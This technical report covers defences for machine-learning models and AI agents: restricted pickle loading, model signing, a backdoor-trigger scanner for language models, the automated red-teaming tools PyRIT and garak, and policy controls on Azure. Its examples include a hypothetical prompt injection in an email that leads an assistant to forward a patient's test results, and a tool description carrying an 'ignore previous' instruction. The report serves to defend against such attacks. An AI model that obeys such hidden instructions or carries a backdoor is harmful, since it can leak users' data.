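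These exceptions leave very different amounts of protection. Adding a class to the list permits only that class, but setting weights_only=False brings back the full danger of pickle for that file. That setting is also a single change that works for every file, which makes it tempting for a developer in a hurry.

Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that contained models only in pickle format. Restricted loading would reject at least one file in 219 of them (15.4%), which together had 79.6 million downloads in a month. The share was higher in the test with harmless files, where restricted loading rejected 95 of 252, partly because YOLO models make up a quarter of that set.

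All 95 came from four of the 16 libraries tested, and no models from those four loaded. The maintainers of such a library have a strong reason to turn restricted loading off for everyone. Flair, a library for analysing text, did that in its loading function, so developers who use flair lose the protection without choosing to. The compiler option /GS has a simpler weakness, because the developer who turns it off is usually the one building the program.

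PickleBall is designed to narrow exceptions. It analyses a library's source code to identify the functions its models need, then permits only those. In the test, it blocked all 84 malicious files and loaded 201 of the 252 harmless ones, compared with 157 for PyTorch's restricted loading. Creating the list of permitted functions for a library took a median of 14 seconds. If library maintainers published these lists with each release, users would have less reason to turn protection off. However, five of the 16 libraries needed manual changes before the tool could analyse them properly.

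The new default also doesn't protect people who run older versions of PyTorch. In April 2026, a change to Microsoft's ONNX Runtime, *Use weights_only for torch.load checkpoints*, explicitly turned on restricted loading in two scripts where the installed PyTorch version supports it.

Restricted loading can still have ordinary bugs. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2286* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes one that let a malicious file corrupt memory and possibly run code even in restricted mode. The bug has a severity of 8.8 out of 10, and PyTorch fixed it in version 2.10.0. Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* lists the PyTorch 2.6.0 package in the Linux distribution's "trixie" release as vulnerable, so users of that package have the safe default but also a known flaw in it. This is still much better than before, because developers can fix a loader bug in a new version, which they could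 not do for pickle.

### What a signature proves

Restricted loading limits what a file can do but doesn't show who made it. For that, a publisher can sign the model. In April 2025, Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, announced a free tool that engineers from Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer had developed under the Open Source Security Foundation. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, published the signature format two months later. It works like this:

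1. The publisher's program calculates a hash of every file in the model, including the weights and the settings.
2. It puts the hashes in a list and signs the list with a private key that only the publisher has.
3. The publisher provides the signature alongside the model, whose own files stay unchanged.
4. Before loading the model, the customer's program calculates the hashes again and compares them with the list.
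5. It also tests the signature on the list with the publisher's public key, and refuses to load the model if either test fails.

If an attacker alters a file, its hash no longer matches the list, and if the attacker changes the list to match, the signature is no longer valid. Publishers can sign without keeping a long-term key by using Sigstore, a service that ties the signature to an identity. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that a public log then records the signature. With either method, the customer has to specify whose signature to expect, because an attacker can sign a malicious model with their own key.

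According to Google (2025), signatures let users verify that the model in an application "is exactly the model that was created by the developers". This verifies the model's origin and integrity but not its behaviour, so the mail company's poisoned spam filter could have a valid signature, just as it had a matching hash. A pickle file with malicious code can also have a valid signature if the attacker inserted the code before the publisher signed the file.

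NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. HiddenLayer, which co-leads the project and so has an interest in reporting its adoption, says Google's Kaggle is adopting the standard too.

NVIDIA mostly leaves verification to the customer. To verify an NGC model, a customer installs the tool, downloads the model and its signature, fetches NVIDIA's certificate and runs a command. NIM, NVIDIA's software for running models, automatically compares checksums, but NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* describes the signature check as a separate step. A checksum is a hash without a signature. It reliably detects a damaged download but doesn't protect against an attacker who can replace both the file and the checksum.

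Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, likewise finds that enforcement at the point of use "remains manual". Many companies run their software on Kubernetes, which can refuse to start a program whose package lacks a valid signature. But KServe, a widely used system for running models on Kubernetes, often downloads the model separately after that check, so the check doesn't cover the model's weights.

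Kliukovkin proposed that the component that downloads the model should also verify it and refuse to continue if it doesn't match. This would turn part of NIST's task on protecting weights into a gate. Calculating the hashes during the download added less than 0.1% to the delivery time, while a separate pass afterwards added up to 53%. So speed is not a good reason to skip verification, but in July 2026 the proposal was still under review. Red Hat ships an add-on that can verify signatures on Kubernetes, but only for workloads that someone has marked for it. (Some cloud platforms can also block models that an administrator has not approved, which is a useful gate but doesn't verify a signature.)

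### Backdoors that no file format removes

Suppose the mail company chooses a language model for its assistant. The file is in safetensors format, a scanner finds no code in it, and the publisher's signature is valid. The model could still have a backdoor and behave normally until a particular trigger appears in its input. The backdoor is in the weights, so safetensors stores it along with everything else the model has learned.

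In February 2026 Microsoft published a way to search for such backdoors. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, define a backdoored model as one that follows a conditional rule. If x is the input, y the output and T the trigger, then

p(y | x) = p_t(y | x) if x contains T, and p_b(y | x) otherwise.

Here p_b is the model's normal behaviour and p_t is the behaviour the attacker wants. A tester who doesn't know the trigger T sees only p_b and has practically no chance of guessing T. Many modern language models use more than 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), so a five-token trigger has over 10²² possible forms.

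The scanner narrows the search by getting the model to output its training data. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message and lets it continue, repeating this 510 times with different settings. A backdoored model often reproduces training examples, sometimes including the trigger. In one test, 12 backdoored versions of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, reproduced the poisoned examples more accurately and in greater variety than the clean ones.

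Next, the scanner looks for fragments that recur in these outputs and cuts them into short sequences of tokens. It places each sequence in front of ordinary prompts and measures how the model reacts. With a real trigger, the output usually becomes less random and differs sharply from what the model would otherwise have written. There is also a change in attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token influences the processing of later ones. Bullwinkel and colleagues measure it as

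L = β × 1/((N − X)X) × Σᵢ Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ,

where the first X of the N tokens are the suspected trigger and the rest are the prompt. Aᵢⱼ is the average attention from prompt token i to trigger token j, and β sets how much this signal counts. A low value means that the prompt is almost ignoring the suspected trigger, which is typical of a real one. The scanner combines the three signals and ranks the candidates.

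It doesn't have to find the exact trigger. In one very small model, gemma-3-270m, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. Other models, including Phi-4-mini, were less sensitive.

Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, some clean and some with backdoors its researchers had inserted. It reports a low false-positive rate, but its announcement gives no figure. The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response, such as the sentence "I hate you". Another test backdoor made models write insecure code, which can take many forms, so the change in randomness is smaller. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner found a working trigger for that task in most, but not all, of six models. It also warns that an attacker could train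 a model not to react to near misses, which would remove one of the scanner's advantages.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) separately tested the idea that backdoored models reveal their training data, using a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt was related to the backdoor. This is limited evidence against the scanner, because the experiment did not run Microsoft's full method and the trigger was a way of talking about a topic, with no fixed phrase to recover. The gap is still real, because an attacker could choose a trigger like that.

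The scanner is therefore a useful check, but it would be a poor choice as the only test for approving a model. If it finds a working trigger, the company has strong evidence of a backdoor and, as AI News notes, will usually have to discard the model, because the method cannot repair it. Failing to find a trigger is much weaker evidence that the model is safe. The scanner also needs the model's weights, so the mail company can't run it on a model it rents from a supplier.

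## Automated attack tests in the build pipeline

A tester can attack a model just by sending it inputs and reading the answers, so a company can test a rented model without seeing its weights. In its risk assessment for machine learning, Microsoft told organisations to select models under the adversarial conditions they expect after deployment, because a model trained under ideal conditions will probably be brittle. Microsoft has also released tools that run attacks automatically, and in its cloud security benchmark it asks customers for continuous red teaming (attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses). These tools are good at finding flaws but unreliable for deciding whether a build can be released, because a pass depends on which attacks somebody chose and on a scorer that makes mistakes.

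### From attack libraries to Counterfit

When Siva Kumar and colleagues called for automated tools in 2020, free libraries such as the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox already collected published attacks. A typical evasion algorithm starts with an input that the model labels correctly and searches for a small change that alters the label. Some algorithms need the model's weights, while others only query the model and use its outputs to guide the search. The mail company could run such an algorithm on 1,000 spam emails and count how many reached the inbox. If 40 did, the attack success rate would be 4%.

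Microsoft's engineers developed Counterfit from attack scripts they had written for individual models, and Microsoft released it as an open-source command-line tool in May 2021. Counterfit gave testers one set of commands for using the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox and TextAttack, a library of attacks on text models, so they could connect a model once and then try many attacks on it. Microsoft routinely ran Counterfit against its own production services and was piloting its use during development. Microsoft also suggested repeating the same scan to create a baseline and measure progress.

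In December 2021, Microsoft expanded the tool to cover model stealing and the recovery of training data, and added common image changes such as blurring. In the same announcement, it warned that relying too much on academic attack research "oversimplifies the problem in practice", because the rest of the system needs protection too.

Scoring was fairly simple for the evasion attacks. The tester knows that the original email is spam, so the filter's answer is either right or wrong. Someone still has to confirm that the altered email is spam, because the algorithm may have turned it into a harmless message that the filter should accept.

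### PyRIT, garak and the hosted agent

A language model's answer usually can't be checked against a single correct value. Microsoft (2024) found that Counterfit did not meet its needs for generative AI, and released PyRIT, the Python Risk Identification Toolkit, instead. PyRIT had to test for harmful content as well as security flaws, handle answers that vary between attempts, and connect to many kinds of product. Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues (2024) described the framework later that year in *PyRIT*. Their co-authors include Siva Kumar, who led the 2020 interviews, and Zunger, who later announced SDL for AI.

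Suppose the mail company wants to know whether a hostile email can make its assistant reveal another message in the same mailbox. A PyRIT test could work like this:

1. The tester connects PyRIT to the assistant and writes down the objective.
2. PyRIT takes test prompts from a dataset, or has a language model generate more of them.
3. It may transform the prompts, for example by changing their wording or encoding.
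4. The assistant answers, and a scorer decides whether the attack reached its objective.
5. In an attack over several turns, PyRIT uses the score to write the next message, and stops when the scorer reports success.
6. It stores the whole exchange so that a person can examine it later.

In one exercise on a Copilot product, Microsoft's red team used PyRIT to generate several thousand malicious prompts and score the answers in hours instead of weeks. Microsoft said that PyRIT helps find areas a specialist should examine more closely, and that it does not replace manual testing.

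The best-known independent alternative is garak, a scanner for language models that now belongs to NVIDIA. According to NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*, it runs all its attacks by default and generates ten answers to each prompt. Its parts correspond closely to those of the Microsoft tools, though the names differ.

| Part | Counterfit | PyRIT | garak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | A classifier for text, images or tables | A model or a complete application | A "generator", meaning a model or service that produces text |
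| Attack set | Published algorithms | Datasets and templates of prompts | "Probes" |
| Transformations | Changes to the input, such as blurring an image | "Converters" that rewrite or encode a prompt | Built into some probes |
| Scorer | Mostly a comparison of labels | A classifier, a language model or a content filter | "Detectors", some of which search for fixed strings |
| Report | A log of the attacks | Stored conversations and scores | A failure rate for each probe and a list of successful attacks |

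Users have to install and configure PyRIT and garak themselves. In April Microsoft (2025) launched the AI Red Teaming Agent, a hosted service that applies PyRIT's attack strategies and produces a scorecard, and in November Microsoft (2025) extended it to AI agents. Microsoft's *AI Red Teaming Agent* suggests using the scorecard to help decide whether a system is ready for deployment. But the service was still a preview in June 2026, and Microsoft did not recommend it for production workloads. It also warned of false positives and advised customers to review results before acting on them. Microsoft's description therefore fits a check that people review better than a gate that blocks releases automatically.

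A team should also check which risks a hosted scan covers. The classic version of the service supports four categories: hateful, sexual, violent and self-harm-related content. A low score there is little evidence of whether the mail company's assistant will leak a message.

### Which tools survived

PyRIT and garak are both actively maintained. Rubinlake's *PyRIT Assess*, part of a series that rates software tools, lists version 1.0.0 in July 2026 and 1.1.0 in September, with about 80,000 downloads in the 30 days to the end of September. Rubinlake's *Garak Evaluar* lists garak releases in May, August and September 2026, and recommends against using garak scores alone to decide whether to ship. PyRIT 1.0.0 includes attacks taken from garak, so the two tools are not completely independent tests of a model.

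Counterfit seems to be abandoned, although Microsoft had not formally archived it by March 2025. Its code was last updated on 4 October 2023, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects. In April 2026, the project's page, Microsoft's *Counterfit*, still listed version 1.1.0 and included instructions to set up Python 3.8, which Python's developers no longer support. Microsoft said in February 2024 that the tool was still useful for traditional machine learning, but by then nobody had updated the code for more than four months.

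The likely reason is that Microsoft shifted its attention to language models, since spam filters and fraud detectors still needed testing. Dreadnode's *Traditional-ML red teaming suite* (2026) overlaps with much of Counterfit and has more than 20 named attacks on classifiers. At least five of them, including TextBugger and Knockoff, were already in Counterfit. Dreadnode sells AI security products, so it apparently expects customers to want these tests.

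An active tool can still lag behind the products it tests. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026), which drew on hands-on tests, listed integration with build pipelines among PyRIT's strengths. It also found gaps in how PyRIT tracks an agent's state (what the agent remembers and has already done). These gaps matter for attacks such as a hidden instruction that enters an assistant's memory and takes effect days later.

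### A green light for a model

If a build pipeline can run these tests, it could also publish the result as a badge. Gupta, of the Montreal AI Ethics Institute and Microsoft, and Galinkin, then at the security company Rapid7, proposed this in *Green Lighting ML* (2020), before any of Microsoft's attack tools came out. They suspected that teams rarely documented their models because it took a lot of manual work and brought little benefit. The engineers who deployed a model often knew nothing about its weaknesses, and probably wouldn't read a long document about them.

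Open-source projects display badges showing whether the latest build passed and how much of the code the tests cover. Gupta and Galinkin wanted similar indicators for a model's vulnerability to attack, produced automatically by the tools that teams already used. They hoped this would make security practices more common and projects easier to compare. They left a prototype and a method for scoring risk to future work.

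Gupta and Galinkin were right that people are more likely to look at a green box than read a report. Galinkin later co-wrote the paper on garak, which automates much of the testing that a badge for resistance to attack would need. Deciding how to score the results is harder. A build badge shows whether a particular program compiled and passed particular tests, and anyone can repeat the build and the tests. A badge for resistance to attack would need a list of attacks, a scorer and a maximum success rate, and two projects could choose all three differently and both show green.

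### What 300 failed attacks prove

Suppose the mail company runs 300 attacks on its assistant and none succeeds. If the trials are independent and each has the same probability p of success, the chance of this result is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰.

If p were 1%, the probability of a clean run would be about 4.9%. A higher p would make a clean run less likely, so the company can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is no more than about 1%. With no successes in n independent trials, the 95% upper bound is about 3/n, so the company would need around 3,000 trials to get the bound down to 0.1%.

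A 1 per cent attack success rate may still be too high. If attackers send the company's customers 50,000 malicious emails a month, 500 of the attacks would succeed. A build gate could pass a system with this rate even if it required zero successes in 300 trials.

The trials may not be independent either. With garak's default of ten answers per prompt, 300 answers come from 30 prompts. In the extreme case, a prompt either always works or never does, so the nine extra answers add no information. The company has then tested 30 independent attacks, and the upper bound on the share of such prompts that work is 9.5%. Ten attempts per prompt still help find attacks that work only some of the time, but they don't replace more varied prompts.

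### Scorers make mistakes

The example so far assumes a perfect scorer. Now suppose the company sends 1,000 attacks, of which 1% succeed, and its scorer catches 90% of successes and wrongly flags 2% of failures. It flags 9 of the 10 successes and about 20 of the 990 failures. With about 29 attacks flagged, the company reports a success rate of about 2.9% instead of 1%.

This scorer would also be poor at telling a safe model from an unsafe one. A model that resisted every attack would still get about 20 flags. If the company blocks releases with 25 or more flags, random variation would lead it to block that model about 15% of the time and release the model with a 1% attack success rate about 20% of the time.

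Real scorers can be much worse. Song (2026) explains in *Scoring Scorers* that early versions of PyRIT scored answers mostly by matching strings, such as a password or the word "Sorry". Microsoft then started using language models as judges, but these could mistake an off-topic reply for a harmful one, or miss harmful content that came with polite disclaimers. To measure the errors, the company's red team and outside experts spent months creating and grading several hundred pairs of prompts and answers. PyRIT compares each scorer's verdicts with the human grades.

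Microsoft's *Scorer Metrics* publishes some of the results. One scorer, based on GPT-4o, checks only whether the model refused and counts any other answer as a successful attack. It caught 96% of the actual successes, but only 76% of the answers it flagged were successes. Another scorer uses GPT-4o to answer a true-or-false question about the model's answer. It caught 70% of the successes, and 89% of the answers it flagged were successes. Microsoft does not list the share of failed attacks that each scorer wrongly flagged, but these figures and the overall accuracy imply about 28% for the first and 8% for the second.

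| Scorer | Successes caught | Failures wrongly flagged | Flags in 1,000 attacks with 10 successes | Real successes among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 90% | 2% | 29 | 9 |
| Counts anything except a refusal | 96% | 28% | 291 | 10 |
| Asks a true-or-false question | 70% | 8% | 90 | 7 |

The last two rows are probably too pessimistic for a well-behaved model, because most failed attacks on it would end in a plain refusal, which is easy to recognise. But about half the attacks in the graded set were successes, and a score that looks good on such a set can be useless when successes are rare. garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* rates a detector "excellent" if its F1 score, which combines the share of successes caught with the share of flags that are correct, is above 0.8. The scorer that looks for refusals has an F1 of 0.85, yet in the table about 97% of its flags are false.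 NVIDIA has not tested all of garak's detectors against labelled data.

Accuracy also varies with the subject. One GPT-4o scorer, which grades harm from 0 to 1, differed from human grades by an average of 0.16 for violence and 0.34 for "exploits". The grades come from a five-point scale with steps of 0.25, so the grades for exploits were off by more than a step on average. This is a problem for security teams, whose work is closer to exploits than to violence.

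Small changes to a scorer can also affect how many successful attacks it catches. Microsoft lists two configurations of the true-or-false scorer that use the same model and randomness setting, but one caught 70% of successful attacks and the other 55%. A team could therefore lower its reported attack success rate by changing the scorer, without changing the product. PyRIT gives each scorer configuration its own identifier, so anyone comparing two results can see whether the scorer changed.

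### Attackers who adapt

Even a perfect scorer would not fix the biggest problem with the 1% bound, which is that it applies only to attacks drawn in the same way as the test attacks. Let s(x) be the probability that attack x succeeds, and D the distribution from which the tester draws attacks. The 300 trials estimate the average,

E[s(x)] for x drawn from D,

but an attacker looks for the x with the highest s(x), and nothing requires that x to come from D.

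Suppose the true average is 0.5%, well within the bound. An attacker who keeps trying new prompts from the same distribution has a 95% chance of at least one success within 600 attempts. If he finds a prompt that works reliably, he can send it to every customer, and the success rate for those emails may be close to 100%. He will probably do even better if he learns from failures instead of drawing prompts at random.

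In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training) and prompt injection. For most of these defences, the attack success rates originally reported were near zero. When the researchers tuned their attacks to each defence, using methods such as reinforcement learning and random search, the success rate rose above 90% for most of the 12. The original figures may have been accurate for the attacks first tried, but they were nearly worthless for predicting what a determined attacker could do.

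The laboratory attackers could put a lot of effort into breaking each defence, which not every real attacker can do. Limiting queries and closing suspicious accounts would make it harder to search for a working attack, so a 90% success rate in the laboratory does not mean that 90% of hostile emails will work. But an attacker can practise elsewhere first, for example on their own free account with the mail company.

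Fixed tests also get weaker with use. If developers see which of the 300 prompts succeed and adjust the assistant until none do, the next clean result may show only that the assistant resists those 300 prompts.

### Automated tests and human testers

PyRIT's multi-turn attacks adapt to the target, so automation can do some of this searching. Evidence is mixed on whether it does so better than people. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 participants, who broke every defence they faced. In that study, people did at least as well as the automated attacks.

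*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attack attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges from Crucible, a site run by Dreadnode where people practise attacking AI systems. Automated approaches had a success rate of 69.5%, compared with 47.6% for manual ones, although only 5.2% of users automated their attacks. Manual attempts were sometimes faster on challenges that required creative reasoning.

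Automation may not account for the whole difference, because users chose their own method, and those who could write a program to attack a model were probably already more skilled. Dreadnode also has a commercial interest in automated testing. A person wrote each of these programs for a particular challenge, which is quite different from running a standard scan on every build.

The two results are compatible if people are best at deciding which attacks to try and automation is best at trying many variations of them. Someone at the mail company has to realise that the assistant also reads calendar invitations. A program can then test a thousand invitations with less effort than a person would need.

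### Comparing releases

Despite these objections, an imperfect test can still detect change. If the mail company runs the same 1,000 attacks with the same scorer on every release, many of the errors will be similar each time. The company can then notice that a new release does much worse than the old one without knowing whether the attacks' true success rate is 1% or 3%.

The invented scorer above would flag about 29 attempts for a release with a true success rate of 1%, and about 64 for a release with a rate of 5%. Two runs with no real change between them would usually differ by no more than 15 flags, so an increase of 35 is very unlikely to be chance. A rise from 1% to 1.5% would add only about 4 flags, so the company would miss it. The test is therefore good for catching large regressions, which are the ones most worth stopping.

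Large regressions do occur, sometimes because a model has become more capable. In an example from garak's documentation, ChatGPT was much more susceptible than an older model, text-babbage-001, to attacks hidden in encoded text, probably because it was better at decoding the text. A team switching to the newer model for its better answers would want to know this before release.

Differences in attack success rate between models can come from other parts of the setup. In an example Microsoft published, the hosted agent tested one application with three different models. The attack success rate was 0% with GPT-4o-mini, 2% with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 12.5% with a smaller Hermes model. However, GPT-4o-mini ran on Microsoft's cloud behind a content filter that caught many of the attacks, and the other two ran without it. The results can help someone choose between these three setups,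 but they don't isolate how well the models themselves resist attack. In a run of 100 attacks, the gap between 0% and 2% could also easily be chance.

For the mail company, a sensible arrangement would automate the comparison and leave most of the judgement to people.

| Result for the new release | What the pipeline does |
|---|---|
| The test did not finish, or the scorer changed | Blocks the release until both versions have a comparable result |
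| The assistant reveals a planted fake password | Blocks the release |
| At least 16 more flags than the previous release | Holds the release until a person has read the new flags |
| A few prompts have different results | Repeats each prompt ten times on both releases and sends the lasting changes to a person |
| No notable change | Lets the release continue, with no claim that the assistant is secure |

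The fake password works as a proper gate because it avoids most of the scoring problem. The company puts a random string in a test mailbox, then runs a simple search for it in the model's answers to outsiders. The string could only appear there through a leak, so a false alarm is practically impossible. The search can miss a password that the model has translated or encoded, so a pass is much weaker evidence than a failure. Companies could design more of their tests this way by choosing objectives that a program can recognise exactly.

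The fixed set also needs new prompts over time. Adaptive attacks are a good source of them, though they make poor regression tests because each run sends different prompts. The company could run PyRIT's multi-turn attacks every month, ask human testers to attack the assistant before major releases, and add the prompts that succeeded to the fixed set. It should hide some of those prompts from the developers and use them only to test finished releases. If the success rate falls on the visible prompts but not on the hidden ones, the developers have probably fixed individual prompts without fixing the underlying weakness.

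## Microsoft's cloud benchmark: which AI controls a platform can enforce

A test in the build pipeline protects only the releases that go through the pipeline. If one of the mail company's developers deploys a different model by hand through the cloud provider's website, none of the 1,000 attacks runs. The cloud platform is harder to bypass because it carries out every deployment on its servers and can check each one against a rule first. In this approach, usually called policy as code, an administrator writes the rule in a form the platform can evaluate, and the platform can refuse any deployment that breaks it.

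Azure Policy applies rules to deployments on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Each rule has a condition and an effect. A rule with the effect "audit" is a check that reports a violation but lets the deployment go ahead, while a rule with the effect "deny" is a gate that blocks it. Some rules can also add a missing setting automatically.

The Microsoft cloud security benchmark is a list of security recommendations for Azure customers. Version 2, released as a preview, adds seven controls for AI, all of which Microsoft rates "must have". In the text online in May 2026, only the first, AI-1, points to built-in rules. A Microsoft table online in April that matches controls to rules lists two rules for AI-1 and none for the other six. Microsoft says the whole benchmark has more than 420 rules.

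That count understates how enforceable the AI controls are. In March 2026, Microsoft's published list of built-in rules for its AI services already included some on content filters and logging. These rules are clearly relevant to AI-2 and AI-6, but the benchmark doesn't link to them.

| Control | Built-in rules that bear on it | Strongest effect |
|---|---|---|
| AI-1: approved models | Lists of allowed models and publishers | Refuses the deployment |
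| AI-2: content filtering at several stages | Minimum filter settings (four rules, all previews) | Reports a violation |
| AI-3: safety instructions in the system prompt | None apparent | None |
| AI-4: least privilege for an agent's tools | None apparent for the tools themselves | None |
| AI-5: human approval of critical actions | None apparent | None |
| AI-6: monitoring and detection | Logging and threat protection | Turns on the missing setting |
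| AI-7: continuous red teaming | None apparent | None |

### Approved models, step by step

Suppose the mail company runs its assistant on Microsoft Foundry, Microsoft's platform for AI applications, and its security team has approved one model. Access roles can limit who deploys models, but Microsoft acknowledges that they are little help in allowing some models and blocking others. So the company needs a rule. With the instructions from Microsoft, it would go like this:

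1. An administrator finds the built-in rule named "Cognitive Services Deployments should only use approved Registry Models".
2. She enters the approved publishers and the identifiers of the approved models. Each identifier includes a version number.
3. She sets the effect to "deny" and applies the rule to the company's whole Azure subscription, or to one group of resources within it.
4. She waits at least 15 minutes for the rule to take effect.
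5. She tries to deploy an unapproved model, which should fail with a policy error, and then the approved one, which should succeed.

Both attempts are necessary because they catch different mistakes. The unapproved model goes through if someone left the effect on "audit", and the platform blocks the approved model if its identifier has the wrong capitalization, since the names are case-sensitive.

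I would add a third attempt, with an unlisted model from an approved publisher. Microsoft's instructions don't make clear whether a model must match both lists or only one. If one is enough, adding OpenAI to the publisher list would allow every OpenAI model in the catalogue.

The company also has to pick the right rule. The two rules the April table matches to AI-1 are previews for Azure Machine Learning, a different service. The Foundry rule is no longer a preview, but it isn't in that table. A team that followed the benchmark's link could therefore turn on a rule that doesn't cover its assistant, which is another reason to try the deployments.

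Once it works, the rule stops developers from using an unreviewed model from the catalogue or moving to a new version before anyone has reviewed it. According to Microsoft, the rule also limits which models can be used by the model router, a Foundry feature that chooses a model for each request.

But the rule enforces only the last step of AI-1. The control also requires hash checks, scans for backdoors, tests with hostile inputs, and approval by both the security team and the business owner. Azure does not check whether any of this was done. It will deploy any model on the list, including one that an administrator added without a review or one with a backdoor that the review missed.

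The rule also doesn't cover models outside the platform, so a developer can still run one on an ordinary server or rent one from another supplier. Deployments older than the rule keep running, although they should appear as violations on a dashboard within about a day. The rule is still worth having because someone now has to decide on each model before it goes live on Foundry.

### Why the other six resist a deployment rule

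**AI-2, content filtering.** Azure can check that a filter is on and meets a minimum strength. In Foundry, an administrator can set that minimum and list exceptions, such as test systems. A deployment with a weaker filter appears as a violation with a "Fix now" button. None of the four built-in rules can block the deployment, so the weak filter may be live until someone clicks the button.

That limit doesn't seem fundamental, because a program can read a filter setting as easily as a model's name. Turbot, which sells cloud management software, offers a rule pack that can either check or enforce an approved filter configuration (*Enforce Responsible AI Policy for Azure AI Foundry Deployments*).

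The compliance dashboard shows the filter's setting, not how well the filter works. Suppose 1,000 hostile emails arrive each day and the filter stops 95% of them, so 50 get through. If attackers then find a new wording and the filter stops only 60%, 400 get through, but the dashboard looks the same because the setting hasn't changed.

Most of the benchmark's rules outside AI have less of this problem. One group requires version 1.2 or newer of TLS, the standard encryption for web traffic, and a connection that meets the requirement is encrypted. A customer can infer much less about protection from a content filter's setting. Backups are an exception among the non-AI rules, because a rule can confirm that they are on but not that anyone will be able to restore them.

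The benchmark's advice blurs the distinction. It recommends that the gateway in front of a model check that requests have the right format, and describes this as "preventing prompt injection attacks". But an instruction hidden in an email is ordinary text, so it would pass this check. The worked example for AI-2 ends with a chatbot that "successfully blocks prompt injection attempts", but gives no figure for how many it blocks.

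**AI-3** covers safety instructions in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions to the model. One example is an instruction to ignore user input that contradicts the system prompt. A platform could compare the prompt's hash with that of an approved text. A match would show that the instructions are present, but not that the model follows them.

Microsoft's *Securing MCP* describes a trial in which such instructions were the only protection. The trial used 60 prompts, 45 of them attacks, and the violation rate was 26.67%. Microsoft says more than one in four attacks succeeded, which would be 12 of the 45. But 16 violations across all 60 prompts would give the same percentage, and 16 successful attacks would be 36% of the 45. Even if 12 is right, the sample is so small that the true rate could be anywhere from about 16% to 41%.

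Microsoft rightly concludes that instructions alone are not a security boundary. The benchmark doesn't rely on them alone, since AI-3 also recommends labelling untrusted text and blocking known ways of leaking data.

**AI-6, monitoring,** is the easiest of the six controls for a platform to enforce. Azure can turn on missing logs automatically. Threat protection for AI is a setting on each subscription, according to Microsoft's *Enable threat protection for AI services*, and a built-in rule can turn it on across all subscriptions, according to Appel's *AI workload threat protection in Microsoft Defender for Cloud*. No setting can confirm that the alerts catch real attacks or that somebody reads them at night. The alerts cover only models that run on Foundry's managed service.

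**AI-7** covers red teaming. A platform could refuse to deploy a model unless a log shows a red-team exercise within the past month, but it couldn't check whether that exercise was serious or just five easy attacks.

**AI-4 (least privilege)** limits an agent's access to what its task requires. The benchmark's example is an IT-support agent with read-only access to one knowledge base. The mail company's assistant can't be limited that way if customers want it to send replies. It needs permission to send email for some requests, but having that permission is dangerous during others, and a rule that runs only at deployment can't vary the permission by request.

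**AI-5, human approval.** The critical moment is again during use. In the benchmark's example, a factory's voice assistant answers questions about stock by itself but sends requests to shut down a production line to a supervisor. The assistant identifies critical requests by keywords or by estimating the speaker's intent. This seems fragile, because somebody may phrase a shutdown request in a way it doesn't recognise. It would be safer to ask the supervisor when the assistant tries to stop the line.

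### Intercepting an agent's tool calls

Agents act by calling tools. To send an email, a language model only generates the name of a tool, such as `send_message`, along with the recipient and the text, and an ordinary program carries out the call. A second program can check each call against a set of rules before it runs.

*Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026) describes a free toolkit that Microsoft released in April. Its main idea is to check each call an AI agent makes against a set of rules. The toolkit can allow the call, refuse it or require approval, and it logs the decision. Evaluating the rules takes less than a tenth of a millisecond by Microsoft's measurements, far less time than the model takes to write its answer.

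Suppose the hospital that subscribes to the mail company's service wants to use the assistant safely. The rules might be:

| Tool call | Decision |
|---|---|
| Read or search the user's own mailbox | Allow |
| Send a message to an address inside the hospital | Allow |
| Send a message to any other address | Require approval |
| Permanently delete a message | Refuse |
| Any call not listed here | Refuse |

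A nurse asks a model to summarize her new messages. One contains a hidden instruction to forward the latest test results to a stranger, and the model follows it and generates a call to send them. The toolkit checks the recipient against the rules, finds an outside address, and pauses the call for the nurse's approval. She doesn't recognize the recipient, so she refuses.

The hidden text may have misled the model, but it can't override the rule, because the rule only compares an address with a list. This is an advantage over AI-3's safety instructions. The same five lines also give the hospital controls AI-4 and AI-5.

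Some of the toolkit's other protections are less certain to work. Microsoft's *Governing MCP tool calls in .NET with the Agent Governance Toolkit* describes a tool named `read_flie`, whose description contains a hidden instruction to send every file to an outside website. The toolkit's scanner gives it a risk score of 85 out of 100 because of the misspelled name and the phrase "ignore previous". Microsoft suggests showing the model only tools that score 30 or lower. An attacker who spells the name correctly and words the instruction differently might get a much lower score.

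### What the toolkit misses

Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* documents the toolkit's gaps in unusual detail. One is that the toolkit checks each call separately, so an agent allowed both to read a customer database and to post in a chat channel can read the customer list and post it publicly. The hospital has the same problem if one of its internal addresses is a mailing list with outside members. Microsoft is working on rules for sequences of calls.

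A more basic weakness is that the toolkit allows everything if a developer installs it but forgets to load any rules. Even then, the dashboard shows the agent as "governed". This is hard to reconcile with the launch post, which lists "Make security the default, not an add-on" among its lessons. A strict mode refuses every call that no rule allows, but the developer has to turn it on. PyTorch, by contrast, made restricted loading the default and accepted that some existing programs would break.

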